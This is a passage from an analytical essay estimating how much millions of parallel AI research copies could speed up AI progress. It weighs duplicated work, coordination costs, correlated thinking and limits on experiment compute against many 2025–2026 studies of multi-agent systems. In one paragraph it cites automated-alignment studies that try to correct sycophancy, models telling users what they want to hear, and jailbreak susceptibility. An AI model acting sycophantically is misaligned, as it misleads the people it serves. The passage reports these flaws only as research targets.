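At λ = 0.7, the average copy contributes about 8% of what each of the original researchers did, and at λ = 0.4 it contributes 0.6%. Either value rules out the strong version of the claim, in which the gain is proportional. The weak version is easier to defend, because the 30-fold speed-up at λ = 0.4 is still three times what Aschenbrenner needs for his argument, although experiments and other bottlenecks would reduce it. At λ = 0.2, the speed-up would fall short of the tenfold he needs even without those bottlenecks.

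All these figures also depend on λ staying the same however large the workforce becomes. A 5,000-fold increase is more than 12 doublings. The NIH's real budget less than doubled, and the Soviet émigrés wrote about 4% to 6% as many papers as the American mathematicians they joined. In the simple case with 10,000 discoveries within reach, λ is about 0.8 for the first few thousand researchers and practically zero for the last few million. Nobody knows whether AI research has enough separate questions open at one time to occupy 20 million researchers usefully. If it doesn't, a value of λ that fits small increases well could be far too high for large ones.

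### Weaker hires, higher wages and scarce posts

Those who expect large gains from copies have a good reply to much of this evidence. When a human field grows, it tends to recruit less able people, because many of the best candidates already work in it. Employers competing for staff also raise wages, so each dollar buys less research, and newcomers compete with everyone else for posts and grants. These effects make the returns to a larger workforce look worse than they are, and none would apply to copies in the same way. Every copy is equally able and draws no salary, and it needs a share of the developer's chips rather than a post or a grant.

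*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) provides the main evidence on weaker hires. Researchers' share of the US labour force has tripled since the 1960s, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Surveys don't record ability, so they inferred it from earnings. People who left research for other graduate work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are weaker than average. Earnings among graduates also became more spread out as universities expanded. In their model, this means that the additional graduates were less able than those who would have gone to university anyway, and that university expansion accounts for most of the decline in researchers' average ability.

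That last inference is the weak point, because Ekerdt and Wu attribute the whole change in the spread of earnings to differences in ability, though pay could have become more unequal for other reasons. In an appendix from July 2026, they add two pieces of evidence that do not depend on pay. Scientists and engineers from a group of Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower test scores than those from a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores did not fall. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for the year of the patent. The patent figures are ambiguous, because later inventors may be just as able but have more to learn before they reach the frontier.

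The US labour force grew about 2.3-fold between 1960 and 2017. If researchers' share of it tripled, their number rose about sevenfold. But if their average ability nearly halved, their combined ability rose only about 3.5-fold. By this rough calculation, an economist who counted researchers without adjusting for ability would find an elasticity of about 0.65 even if no researchers duplicated each other's work.

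On these figures, an estimate of λ based on headcounts would need to be divided by 0.65. An estimate of 0.4 would become about 0.6, which would raise the speed-up in the running example from 30-fold to nearly 190-fold. An estimate of 0.7 would become slightly more than one, which would mean no penalty for duplicated work.

That correction is probably too large. It accepts the full 49%, and it applies a change that took 57 years to estimates that often compare countries or cover shorter periods, over which the mix of people in research changed less. Weaker hires also can't explain the natural experiments. The Soviet mathematicians were better than the people they joined, and Lerchenmueller found no sign that the NIH had used its extra money on systematically worse projects. Scarce posts and altered incentives can explain much of what happened in those cases.

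Some duplication would remain even among equally able researchers with no careers to protect, because none of them can know what the others are about to find. A single developer could reduce it by giving each copy a different task and sharing every result, which competing human laboratories seldom do. The developer would still need to know which tasks were different, and copies of one system may be more likely than people to have the same idea. Values of λ from about 0.4 to 0.8 seem defensible for copies, giving speed-ups of 30-fold to 900-fold in the running example.

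A severe penalty would also give the developer a reason to run fewer copies at higher speed, since λ applies only to researchers working in parallel. At λ = 0.4, 20 million copies at human speed would speed up progress 30-fold. Suppose the developer instead ran 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed, giving up half its total output. Their number would speed up progress 3.6-fold and their speed another 100-fold, for a total of about 360-fold. The developer would get the full benefit only if every other part of the research, including the experiments, could also go 100 times as fast.

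## Coordination costs in growing teams

A developer has to find a different task for each of 20 million copies to keep them from repeating one another's work. The copies also have to share what they find, check results before anyone builds on them, and combine the sound results into a single working system.

Coordination costs are more serious when they take up a growing share of each person's time as the team expands than when that share stays fixed. If every researcher needs a full-time reviewer, half the staff only review, whatever the team's size. This halves output, but doubling the staff still doubles it. If the share of time spent on coordination rises with headcount, the elasticity of output with respect to headcount falls, and past some size another recruit can reduce total output.

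### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. The newcomers need training from the people who already understand the project, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

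A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. In the running example, 4,000 researchers form about 8 million pairs and 20 million copies form about 200 trillion, so multiplying headcount by 5,000 multiplies the number of pairs by about 25 million.

Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that time coordinating with each colleague. A team of 20 has 610 hours a week left for its actual work, and a team of 40 has 820. A team of 60 has only 630, and a team of 81 has none.

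The formula counts possible links, since nobody in a large organisation talks to everyone else. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) make this point in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, which applies Brooks's ideas to AI agents. They had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. That is weak evidence for a best team size, because token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

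### Hierarchy and modular design

Organisations reduce the number of communication links by grouping people. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 495 links instead of 4,950. If 20 million copies each reported to one manager, and each manager had ten subordinates, there would be just under 20 million links. About a tenth of the copies would be managers, a small share that would not grow with the number of copies.

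The larger problem is lost information. Such a hierarchy would have about eight levels of managers, so a finding might have to go up eight levels and down eight more to reach the copy that needed it. If each manager passed on a tenth of what it received, a ten-millionth of the detail would reach the top. Copies would also have to wait for their managers. Wu and colleagues tested a design with specialists around a central coordinator, and it roughly matched other systems on quality and token use but took longer to finish.

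Modular design reduces how much teams need to communicate. Engineers split a system into parts and agree on how the parts will connect, so each team can change its own part freely. But in research, someone has to choose the boundaries before anyone knows which ideas will work. An idea that requires changing several parts at once then becomes harder to try.

A shortage of good direction could limit a large team even if communication took no time. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory whose leader divides a fixed amount of attention among projects. Output rises less than proportionally with the work others carry out, with an elasticity that Fourie assumes is between 0.4 and 0.8. At the middle value of 0.6, a 5,000-fold increase in that work raises output about 170-fold. If the leader's judgement doubles along with everything else, output doubles. The model is therefore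 a better description of a developer whose human staff still choose the directions than of one whose copies can choose them too, although it leaves out the effort of getting many leaders to agree.

Large teams also seem to develop existing ideas more often than small teams do, and to produce disruptive work less often. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found this pattern across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the earlier work it drew on. Part of the reason could be that large teams form around established problems, which attract funding. But most of the difference also appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so the subject and the choice of people cannot explain all of it.

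The finding is about the size of a team, not of a whole field, so a developer could respond by running two million teams of ten copies. It would then need a way to compare the teams' results and decide which ones everybody else should use.

### What copies avoid and what remains

Much of what Brooks described would not apply to copies. A new copy can start with the same training and background material as the others, without years of education or weeks of introduction to the project, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Copies can share code and experiment logs directly. They won't leave to found a rival company, and they have no careers that would give them a reason to hide a promising result. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers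 can usefully work together.

The advantage of identical knowledge fades as soon as the copies start work. After a week on different problems, each copy knows things the others don't and has to write them down for the others to read. The copies still have to choose directions that don't overlap, decide which results to trust, and merge changes that may conflict.

Rivalry could also return if a developer allocated its resources by competition. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running system in which about ten thousand AI agents have done research, though not all at once. A few hundred lead agents write proposals, AI judges score them, and the winners receive computing power and direct groups of around a hundred agents. A person sets the budget and the broad topic but assigns no tasks.

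When that person asked for better ways to initially train language models, one group reported a method that reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred, because writing a proposal takes an agent almost no effort. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with simpler ways of organising the same agents, so their work is better evidence of which coordination problems remain than of how to reduce them.

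### Experiments with groups of AI agents

In smaller experiments, the results depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so each extra member left less for the others. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents.

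On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent, because different agents could separately study a company's filings, news coverage and operations. On Minecraft planning tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and assembling them. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did useful work.

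The teams took between 58% and 515% more reasoning turns than a single agent, and the number of turns more than tripled when the team doubled. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, too few to justify extrapolating that trend to millions. If the overhead stayed at 515%, 20 million copies would do the work of about 3 million, which is still 800 times the developer's original staff. Coordination would cancel most of the gain only if the overhead kept growing.

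Coordinating agents does not have to use many tokens. In the system that *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes, the coordinating agent used about 0.2% to 0.5% of all tokens, compared with 8% to 11% in a rival design. But token counts don't include the time agents spend waiting or the work they do on the wrong thing.

Having agents share a budget is also the wrong way to test what a developer gains by adding copies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Because the time is short, ideas getting harder to find would hardly affect the results. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this design.

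*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) ran one, four or eight agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and ranked the results against those of the human entrants. After 24 hours, one agent had beaten 57% of entrants on average, four had beaten 71% and eight had beaten 72%. Four agents matched one agent's 24-hour result in only three hours, but adding four more barely improved the result at 24 hours.

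The agents built on one another's best solutions, which was essential. Eight agents working separately improved quickly at first but stopped at the level one agent could reach alone. Each agent also had its own chip for experiments, so experiment compute grew with the number of agents, which would not happen in the running example.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, gave groups of agents six hours to rebuild well-known programs from scratch. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

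These scores understate the gain in speed, because the last tests are presumably harder to pass than the first. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, while eight agents took until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, an elasticity of 0.4. This estimate is rough because the checks were half an hour apart.

Nobody managed the agents in this experiment. They announced which piece of work they were taking, reviewed one another's changes and merged them into a shared version. When there were 32 agents, one of them found an error in a change that several others had approved, and they withdrew their approval until its author fixed it. When there were 1,024, some specialised in merging other agents' work. The system also forwarded every new finding to every other agent, which is practical for a thousand agents but not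 for 20 million.

*AutoScientists* (2026) projects that going from two agents to nine would make experiments on training a small language model go 3.25 times as fast, if all the agents could run fully in parallel. The table shows results as elasticities where they can be converted.

| Experiment | Number of agents | Speed-up | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 1 to 4 | about 8-fold | 1.5 |
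| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 4 to 8 | little or none | near 0 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 8 to 128 | about 3-fold | 0.4 |
| *AutoScientists* | 2 to 9 | 3.25-fold, projected | 0.8 |

Elasticity can exceed one because a lone agent tends to get stuck improving one mediocre solution, while a few agents pursue several alternatives. This benefit runs out quickly as more agents are added.

In other experiments, adding agents brought no gain, or even a loss. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks, but brought no improvement on the task closest to AI research, training a small language model better. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), going from 64 agents to 256 did not significantly change quality, and about 45% of the 256 chose to do nothing. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that an agent allowed to run several training jobs at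 once spent its time fixing coordination failures and did worse than when it ran them one at a time.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether many small teams do better than one large one. A hundred agents had 12 hours to work on problems that a computer could score, such as speeding up chip code or writing formal proofs. Ten teams of ten beat one team of a hundred by 8% to 30% on all four problems where both were tried. The large team also did worse than a team of 64. Members tended to copy whichever solution was ahead, so a large team soon stopped exploring alternatives. The software may have contributed, since the message board in the largest teams listed only new and unread posts.

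On three problems, teams with a manager agent that assigned all the work did worse than both leaderless teams and agents working alone, because the other agents had to wait for the manager and learned of each other's findings only through it.

The small teams gained from luck as well as cooperation, since only the best team's result counted. Wang and colleagues show that if scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N independent attempts exceeds the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. This gain grows very slowly, so going from a hundred attempts to 20 million would only about double it. Picking out the best attempt also requires a reliable score.

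The experiments suggest that a few agents can work together very well, that larger groups gain much less, and that organisation matters more as groups grow. This fits a duplication exponent, λ, that falls as the workforce expands, which favours the lower part of the 0.4 to 0.8 range for a 5,000-fold increase. But these agents are less capable researchers than the copies in the example, and probably worse at working together. The copies could also work on better ways to coordinate.

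### Assigning directions to parallel agents

Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision compared two ways of dividing research among AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that nine agents shared 800 hours of work, posting findings to a forum and exchanging code. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two people closed 23%. When the agents chose their own starting directions, they soon crowded into a few approaches. They progressed much faster and ended with a better result when each was assigned a different direction.

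A person can write the list of directions for nine agents in an afternoon, but millions of copies would have to write the list themselves. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could compress months of research into hours, but they did not vary the number of agents, so their result does not support that estimate.

Checking whether the discoveries were useful was harder than producing them. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a full-size model with Anthropic's real training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Later work was more successful, with Anthropic reporting that agents closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version it released. Findings from small models can therefore carry over to full-size ones, but someone has to test each finding at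 full size before relying on it.

### When AI multiplies code

Anthropic's experience offers some evidence on which costs grow first when engineers produce much more. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

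Human review then became a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that the steps that have not sped up limit the whole process. Employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than Anthropic could pursue. The company now has Claude review every change as well. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This makes it a useful addition to human review, though it would have missed most of those bugs.

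Humans could not review everything that 20 million copies produced. If all 4,000 original researchers did nothing else, each would have less than six seconds to check a copy's full day of work. The copies would have to check one another's work. Even if that took half of them, the developer would still have 10 million left for research. But the checks would be much less useful if copies tended to miss the mistakes that other copies made.

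## Copies that think alike

Copies may overlook the same things when they look for ideas as when they check one another's work. Twenty million copies all start with the same training, while four thousand people bring different educations and past projects to a research problem.

### Cloning Ava

In one thought experiment, an AI lab employs an exceptionally talented engineer, Ava, and has a machine that can copy her. To add n researchers, the lab can either make n copies of Ava or hire n other engineers.

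Defenders of proportional returns would copy Ava rather than hire more people. They expect later hires to be weaker on average, as in growing human fields, whereas every copy is as good as Ava. The copies would start with no ideas or training beyond Ava's, but they could learn new skills and have new ideas over time, as engineers do throughout their careers.

Sceptics accept this for the first few copies but expect returns to diminish after that. In a large company staffed entirely by Avas, nobody would notice what Ava tends to miss. They also think science depends on disagreement between people who see a problem differently. Trammell makes a similar point about AI systems, whose biases are highly correlated across instances. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have.

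The two sides are partly answering different questions. If later hires are much weaker than Ava, her copies could easily do more than those hires would. But proportional returns require a thousand Avas to do a thousand times the work of one, and the comparison with weaker hires doesn't show that they would.

### When only the best idea counts

Suppose many copies each propose a solution to the same problem, and the developer tests them all and uses only the best. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, as Wang and colleagues assumed for parallel attempts, the best of 1,000 independent ideas is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9.

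Correlation between the copies reduces both figures. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a simple model of agents that share some of their judgement. Applied to ideas, it gives:

quality = √ρ · W + √(1−ρ) · ε

W is the part of an idea's quality shared by all copies working on a problem, ε is the part that differs from copy to copy, and ρ is the correlation between copies. Both W and ε have mean zero and standard deviation one. When the copies' usual approach suits the problem, W is high and all their ideas are better than usual; when it doesn't, all their ideas are worse. These effects cancel out over many problems. Choosing the best idea benefits only from the differences between copies, so correlation multiplies the benefit by √(1−ρ).

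At ρ = 0.5 that factor is about 0.71, which lowers 3.2 to 2.3 and 4.9 to 3.4. The best of a million correlated ideas is then only slightly better than the best of 1,000 independent ones. The table applies the same calculation to the 20 million copies in the running example. The last row uses the average correlation that Li and Hai measured between repeated answers from the same model.

| Correlation between copies (ρ) | Best of 20 million ideas, in standard deviations above the mean | Number of independent ideas with an equally good best |
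|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 20 million |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | about 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | about 9,000 |
| 0.84 | 2.2 | about 40 |

The best of 4,000 independent ideas, one from each of the developer's original researchers, would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. This comparison somewhat understates the copies' relative performance. The original researchers' ideas are correlated too, since they read the same papers and often trained in the same departments. The copies' average idea should also be better, since each copy matches a top researcher. A higher average raises the best idea by the same amount.

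The bell curve may also understate how much the best idea is worth. If each extra standard deviation makes an idea ten times as valuable, the best of 20 million independent ideas would typically be worth about 60 times as much as the best of 4,000. If the copies' ideas had a correlation of 0.5 and the people's ideas had none, the copies' best idea would typically be worth only about 1.6 times as much.

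This model suits a search for one thing, such as a better training algorithm, when a reliable test can identify the best candidate, but not work in which each contribution adds to a total. If a thousand copies each fix a different bug, the developer has a thousand fixes. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of fixes, but it makes the number less predictable, because if one copy can't fix a certain kind of bug, the others probably can't either. If most AI progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, as Favaro and Clark argue, similar copies would lose much less than the table suggests.

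Sameness does the most damage when copies vote or check one another's conclusions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent opinions N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes, so at ρ = 0.5 even 20 million reviewers would count as only two independent ones.

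### How alike language models are

Li and Hai asked 28 models to check facts, mathematical solutions and computer code, and to say which statements were true. When the same model answered the same question several times, its underlying judgements had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. The judgements of models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth about 1.08 independent estimates, and 30 from different models about 1.65.

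More capable models seem to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when six leading models judged which of two answers was better, they provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges.

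Models also share failures that voting cannot fix. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected share was only about 2.3%.

All these results are about errors on questions with known answers. Some questions mislead almost anyone, so people would share errors too. Short questions also give a model few chances to vary. A copy that worked on a project for weeks would make thousands of choices, any of which could lead it to try something new.

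Evidence on open-ended tasks is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 50 answers from each of 25 models to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. If each model had its own distinct style, the 50 most similar answers would all have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. In their own test, about 80% of answers compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of other comparisons. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study included human answers for comparison. However, Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's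 did.

Researchers can also test how much a model gains from repeated attempts. They usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this measure to HumanEval, an early programming test. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, tends to raise the success rate for one attempt more than for many. In *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the benefit of this training for a small mathematics model shrank as the number of attempts grew. With the training, 83% of answers were duplicates, compared with 58% for the model without it at a low-randomness setting. Part of that repetition is harmless, because a model that is right more often will repeat the right answer more often.

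Tests of leading models suggest that repeated attempts help least on work that resembles research. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using several attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks such as software engineering, where each step builds on the last.

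AI research agents also converge. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents look for ways to correct flaws in small models. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique from the literature. Starting again may not help, because *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent runs arrive at the same strategies and fail in the same ways.

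This convergence did not obviously hurt the results. Across the ten flaws that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied, teams that explored more widely did not score better. Agents also switched techniques when a different one worked better, so some of the convergence was sensible. However, *FML-bench* (2025) found that among research agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to do better, although the agents differed in other ways too.

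### Making copies differ

A developer could try to make the copies think less alike, most easily by giving them different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of distinct ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports larger gains in the variety of product ideas when the model took on varied personas and worked within set constraints, but people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

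Giving copies different instructions does not always produce better answers. *Model Capability Dominates* tested whether assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt at competition mathematics problems would make errors less correlated. Changing the instructions moved the score by at most about two points, while using a better model raised it by eight.

Personas can even make groups less varied. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals. Agents playing experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, though these scored slightly higher for quality than those from agents playing junior researchers of equal rank, which were the most varied. Enlarging a group from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about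 3.1 to 3.3. The lack of variety seems to have arisen mainly because agents moved towards agreement during discussion.

Keeping copies apart does not solve the problem by itself. In the product study, diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session, presumably because each session tended to produce the model's most likely idea. Copies may do best when they know which ideas the others have taken but don't have to agree with one another. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) found that a model's solutions stayed more varied during training when it generated them in sequence instead of in parallel, although working in sequence takes longer.

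Assigning agents different starting points has produced some of the clearest gains. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes search agents that opened with nearly identical queries and then failed in similar ways. Generating a pool of opening queries and choosing the most different ones improved results by five to seven points with the same computing power. In the weak-to-strong project, the assigned directions were deliberately vague, such as "reweight the training data". According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents with assigned directions closed just over four times as much of the gap as the human researchers, while agents without them closed almost three times as much. Sameness therefore reduced the second group's result by perhaps a third.

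The same approach failed in a later test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave five agents five different human ideas for making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. At first the team's proposals were as varied as if they were spread evenly across about 3.7 types of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that started from one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. Both kinds of team ended at about 1.3, and the varied start did not lead to a better result. The agents could all see which methods scored best, so they had good reason to copy those methods. Different starting points may help more on problems where nobody yet knows what works.

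Training could make copies differ more deeply. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training a small model for originality made its proposals cover the equivalent of about 1.4 more types of research, out of seven. Trammell expects that fine-tuning, and systems that keep learning as they work, will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Copies that had worked on different projects for months would also have different memories. The correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families suggests that making copies differ will be difficult, since those models already differ in training data and design. But their developers mostly pursued similar goals, and a developer that trained its copies to be different might do better.

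Making the copies more varied could be worthwhile even if their average idea became considerably worse. By the earlier calculation, lowering the correlation among 20 million copies from 0.84 to 0.5 would improve the best idea by about 1.7 standard deviations, so the developer would still gain unless the average idea became worse by more than that.

The developer would still have to recognise the best idea. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model answered correctly. In AI research, it usually takes an experiment to find out which proposal is right, and copies that think differently would give the developer more proposals to test.

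## Experiments and the computing power they need

Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model. Researchers can't accurately predict from theory whether a different mix of data or a new training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. They often have to repeat the test on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one.

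This kind of exploratory work uses most of developers' research computing power. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

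Starting more copies doesn't give a developer more chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in autumn 2025, and that roughly 600,000 of them were not serving models. If the developer in the running example had the same hardware and used all 600,000 for experiments, each of its 4,000 researchers would have about 150 chips. With 20 million copies, about 33 would have to share each chip, so each copy would get about 45 minutes of chip time a day.

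### How easily thinking replaces computing power

The basic equation has no term for experiment compute. Tadepalli leaves it out too, while noting that it could hold back progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add it with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

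K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. F is research effort before any loss to duplicated work, so the pace of progress at a given level of technology is proportional to F^λ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a developer that minimizes its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by σ percent.

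If σ is above one, thinking can replace experiments well enough that effort keeps growing strongly as the developer adds copies. If σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). Effort still grows without limit, but with equal weights, doubling it takes four times as many copies. If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and effort approaches a ceiling as copies are added. If σ is zero, every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, and extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

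In the running example, let K and L both equal one when the developer has its 4,000 human researchers, and let γ be one half. With 20 million copies, L rises to 5,000 and K stays at one. At σ = 0.83, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is about −0.2, and 5,000^−0.2 is about 0.18. Effort is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18)^−5, or about 14. With unlimited copies, the second term would vanish and effort would be 0.5^−5, or 32.

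| σ | Effort with 200,000 copies | Effort with 20 million copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 19-fold | 1,600-fold | none |
| 1 | 7-fold | 71-fold | none |
| 0.83 | 5-fold | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.4-fold | 4.7-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold | just under 2-fold | 2-fold |

At σ = 0.5, the developer gets nearly all the possible benefit from the first 200,000 copies. Duplicated work reduces the gain further. If effort rises 14-fold and λ is between 0.4 and 0.8, progress would be only about three to eight times as fast, short of the tenfold increase Aschenbrenner expects.

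Equal weights also overstate labour's contribution. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, the weight on each input should match its share of spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts computing power's share of research spending at 59% to 75%. With a weight of two thirds on computing power, 20 million copies would raise effort about 17-fold at σ = 1. At σ = 0.83 the gain would be about fivefold, and it would stay below eightfold however many copies were added.

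A developer facing a low σ could switch some chips from running copies to running experiments. By Epoch AI's estimates, running 10 million copies instead of 20 million would free enough chips to raise experiment compute by about 40%. With equal weights and σ = 0.83, effort would then rise 16-fold instead of 14-fold, so the chips needed for the second 10 million copies would add more to effort if they ran experiments.

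OpenAI is currently moving chips from experiments to AI labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably thinks this labour is worth more than the experiments it displaces. But the share may have started very low, so the decision is weak evidence of the value of the 20 millionth copy.

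### What developers' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from developers' past choices. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, researchers became much more expensive relative to computing power. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest that one input can easily replace the other.

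The companies did respond in this way. When Whitfill and Wu used the raw amount of research compute as the input, they found σ = 2.58, well above one.

They then tried a version in which useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. The input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Computing became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

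The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a developer can learn what it needs from experiments of a fixed size. If it can, researchers have gained far more computing power as it became cheaper, and have used it in place of labour. If experiments must grow with the leading models, researchers have had to spend more and more to run the same number of them.

Neither version is clearly better. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ a great deal. This counts against the higher estimate. However, the frontier version depends more heavily on the worst data.

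Developers don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes research from training in those figures. If everything except the final training runs counts as research, Denain and Wu's estimate implies that research used about nine times as much computing power as training, rather than one third as much.

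Getting the ratio wrong would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. But by assuming a constant ratio, Whitfill and Wu also assume that the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they want to measure, never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

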